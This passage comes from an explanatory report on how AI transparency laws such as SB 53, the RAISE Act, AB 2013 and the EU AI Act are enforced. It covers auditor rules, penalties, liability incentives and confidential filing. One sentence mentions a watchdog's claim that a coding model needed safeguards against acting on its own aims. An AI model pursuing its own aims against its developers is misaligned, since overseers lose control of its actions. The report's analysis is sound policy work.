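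The power to demand answers matters as much as the size of the fine. SB 53 includes no routine inspection of developers' test logs, so California will mostly depend on employees, journalists and researchers to notice problems. The Commission can ask a developer how many tests it ran, and a false answer is an offence even if the published document was vague rather than false.

| Law | What the developer publishes | Format | Maximum penalty |
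|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Free text | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Free text, apart from the ownership statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| AI Act (EU) | Summary of training data | Official template | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
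| AB 2013 (California) | Documentation of training data | Free text on 12 topics | $2,500 per violation |

The last figure comes from Shen and colleagues. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty, so they expect the state to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check developers' claims. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. A developer may pay these auditors, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that makes material misrepresentations in its reports could lose the state's recognition.

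The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of a developer's compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work, negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or assign someone who worked on the same subject for that client in the past year. They must keep their evidence for ten years. The state can deregister auditors that break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

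Each audit report must describe any material gaps in the records or access the auditor had. If the invented developer let an auditor see the logs of twelve tests but not the full list of jobs, the auditor would have to include that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and neither law requires anyone to publish it.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step towards a system that requires more audits. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

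### Federal bills

Congress has not passed such a requirement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

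Losing permission to release the model would change the invented developer's calculation more than a moderately larger fine would. If each month of delay costs $20 million, a six-month suspension would cost $120 million. With a 39% chance of detection, the expected cost of the suspension alone is about $47 million, assuming the government always imposes it when it detects a violation.

### Accusations against developers so far

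California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 yet. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, because OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

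The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written itself. Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This at least leaves a public record, like an amended entry in a trial registry.

In Europe, the AI Office has sent its first requests for information but does not appear to have fined any general-purpose model provider. It has had the power to impose such fines for only four months.

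### Enforcement in other fields

US regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in its machine learning, which it did not. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. In January 2025, the SEC found that the restaurant technology company Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its voice system removed the need for people to take orders, when people were still handling most of them. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances.

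These cases show that a regulator can prove a false claim about AI when it can obtain internal records. The fines would be small for a large AI developer, although a public finding of deception probably does more harm than the fine. The SEC protects investors, so it has less reason to pursue a misleading safety claim that nobody relied on when buying shares.

Regulators don't always use the penalties they have for missing disclosures. The FDA, for example, can charge more than $10,000 a day for overdue clinical trial results once it has given notice, so a year's delay could cost over $3.6 million. Yet it has fined nobody for this in the last five years. About 70% of the trials that very probably had to report results did so anyway, so researchers evidently have other reasons to comply. But those who don't comply have learned that an FDA reminder usually isn't followed by a fine.

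Food labelling had even less enforcement. The FDA found wrong vitamin figures on 48% of the products it sampled in 1994, but Shen and colleagues report that it won only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

Even when regulators don't act, the US Lanham Act lets companies sue rivals over misleading descriptions of their products, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. AI developers have the skill to re-run each other's benchmarks, so they might be good at policing scores like the one in claim (a). They would be less useful for claim (d), which they can't check without the developer's records. Rivals with secrets of their own may also avoid suing, because a round of lawsuits would open everyone's records to the courts.

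### When liability makes developers say less

Penalties can also discourage honest disclosure. Suppose the developer did train on news archive X, and admitting it would create a 10% chance of a $50 million copyright judgment, an expected cost of $5 million. A vague summary that breaks AB 2013 costs at most $2,500 per violation, so even a hundred violations would cost only $250,000. Copyright claims can be far larger than $50 million. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

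Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally choose to break a disclosure law if obeying it exposes them to more serious liability. Copyright owners have little reason to sue under AB 2013 because they would have to show that the missing disclosure itself made them lose money, and they could win only restitution or a court order.

SB 53 similarly discourages developers from making specific promises. If a framework names fifteen tests, the attorney general can check whether the developer ran each one, but a promise of "appropriate testing" leaves almost nothing to check. The law lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of detail. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to promise less, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex has probably made that advice more persuasive.

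Research on company accounts suggests that penalties can lead companies to disclose less. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied companies involved in 827 US lawsuits over their disclosures. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information, and there was no sign that its quality had improved.

Liability can also encourage disclosure. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Skinner found that companies gave advance warning of about 25% of very disappointing quarterly results, compared with less than 10% of other results. One likely reason is that investors tend to sue when bad news arrives suddenly, so staying silent is risky too. Whether liability encourages or discourages disclosure therefore seems to depend on the consequences of staying silent. Under current AI laws, a developer faces fairly minor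 consequences for leaving out anything not specifically required.

### Proposals to make honesty safer

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of California's auditor law included one. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed this provision, and in the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

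The original version would have given developers a strong reason to give auditors access, but also a reason to look for the most lenient auditor. Injured people would have had to disprove a certificate based on records they had never seen. The final version avoids these problems but offers developers much less in return for an audit.

A safe harbour can also protect particular kinds of statement. In 1995, Congress shielded companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that came with proper warnings. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology and drug companies then published more forecasts. But the sued companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied disclosed less after being sued, despite this protection. For AI, a similar rule could protect developers that promptly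 correct their own errors. SB 53's good-faith exception already provides some of this protection, but a developer can't be sure in advance that a court will find its mistake reasonable.

#### Confidential filing

Developers may tell a regulator things they would not tell the public. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York will have a similar system. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

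Confidentiality removes some of the legal and commercial risk of candour, but it also removes most of the people who might spot an error. An early draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments. Now only officials with a specific need to know can read the summaries, and the state's annual report on safety incidents will be anonymous and aggregated. The method relies on officials who have the time and skill to question what they receive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, who support SB 53's approach, write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI. (Some contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.)

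#### Specific questions

Lawmakers can also make omissions easier to penalize by requiring specific facts. A form could ask, for example, how many dangerous-capability tests the developer ran on a model. The developer could not then give an answer that was true but misleading. If it wrote "twelve" and a log listed fifteen, the state would not have to argue about how readers understood the answer, and a claim of good faith would be much harder to believe. The form would need to define "test" so that the developer could not leave out the other three by calling them "experiments".

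Such a question also protects honest developers, because every competitor has to answer it and no developer looks worse just for raising the subject. The penalty for leaving it blank still has to exceed what the developer would lose by answering. Shen and colleagues add that a law should name one agency to enforce it, give the agency enough money, and set penalties in proportion to the violation.

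New York may soon be able to ask developers for the number of tests without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office issue rules with "additional reporting or publication requirements".
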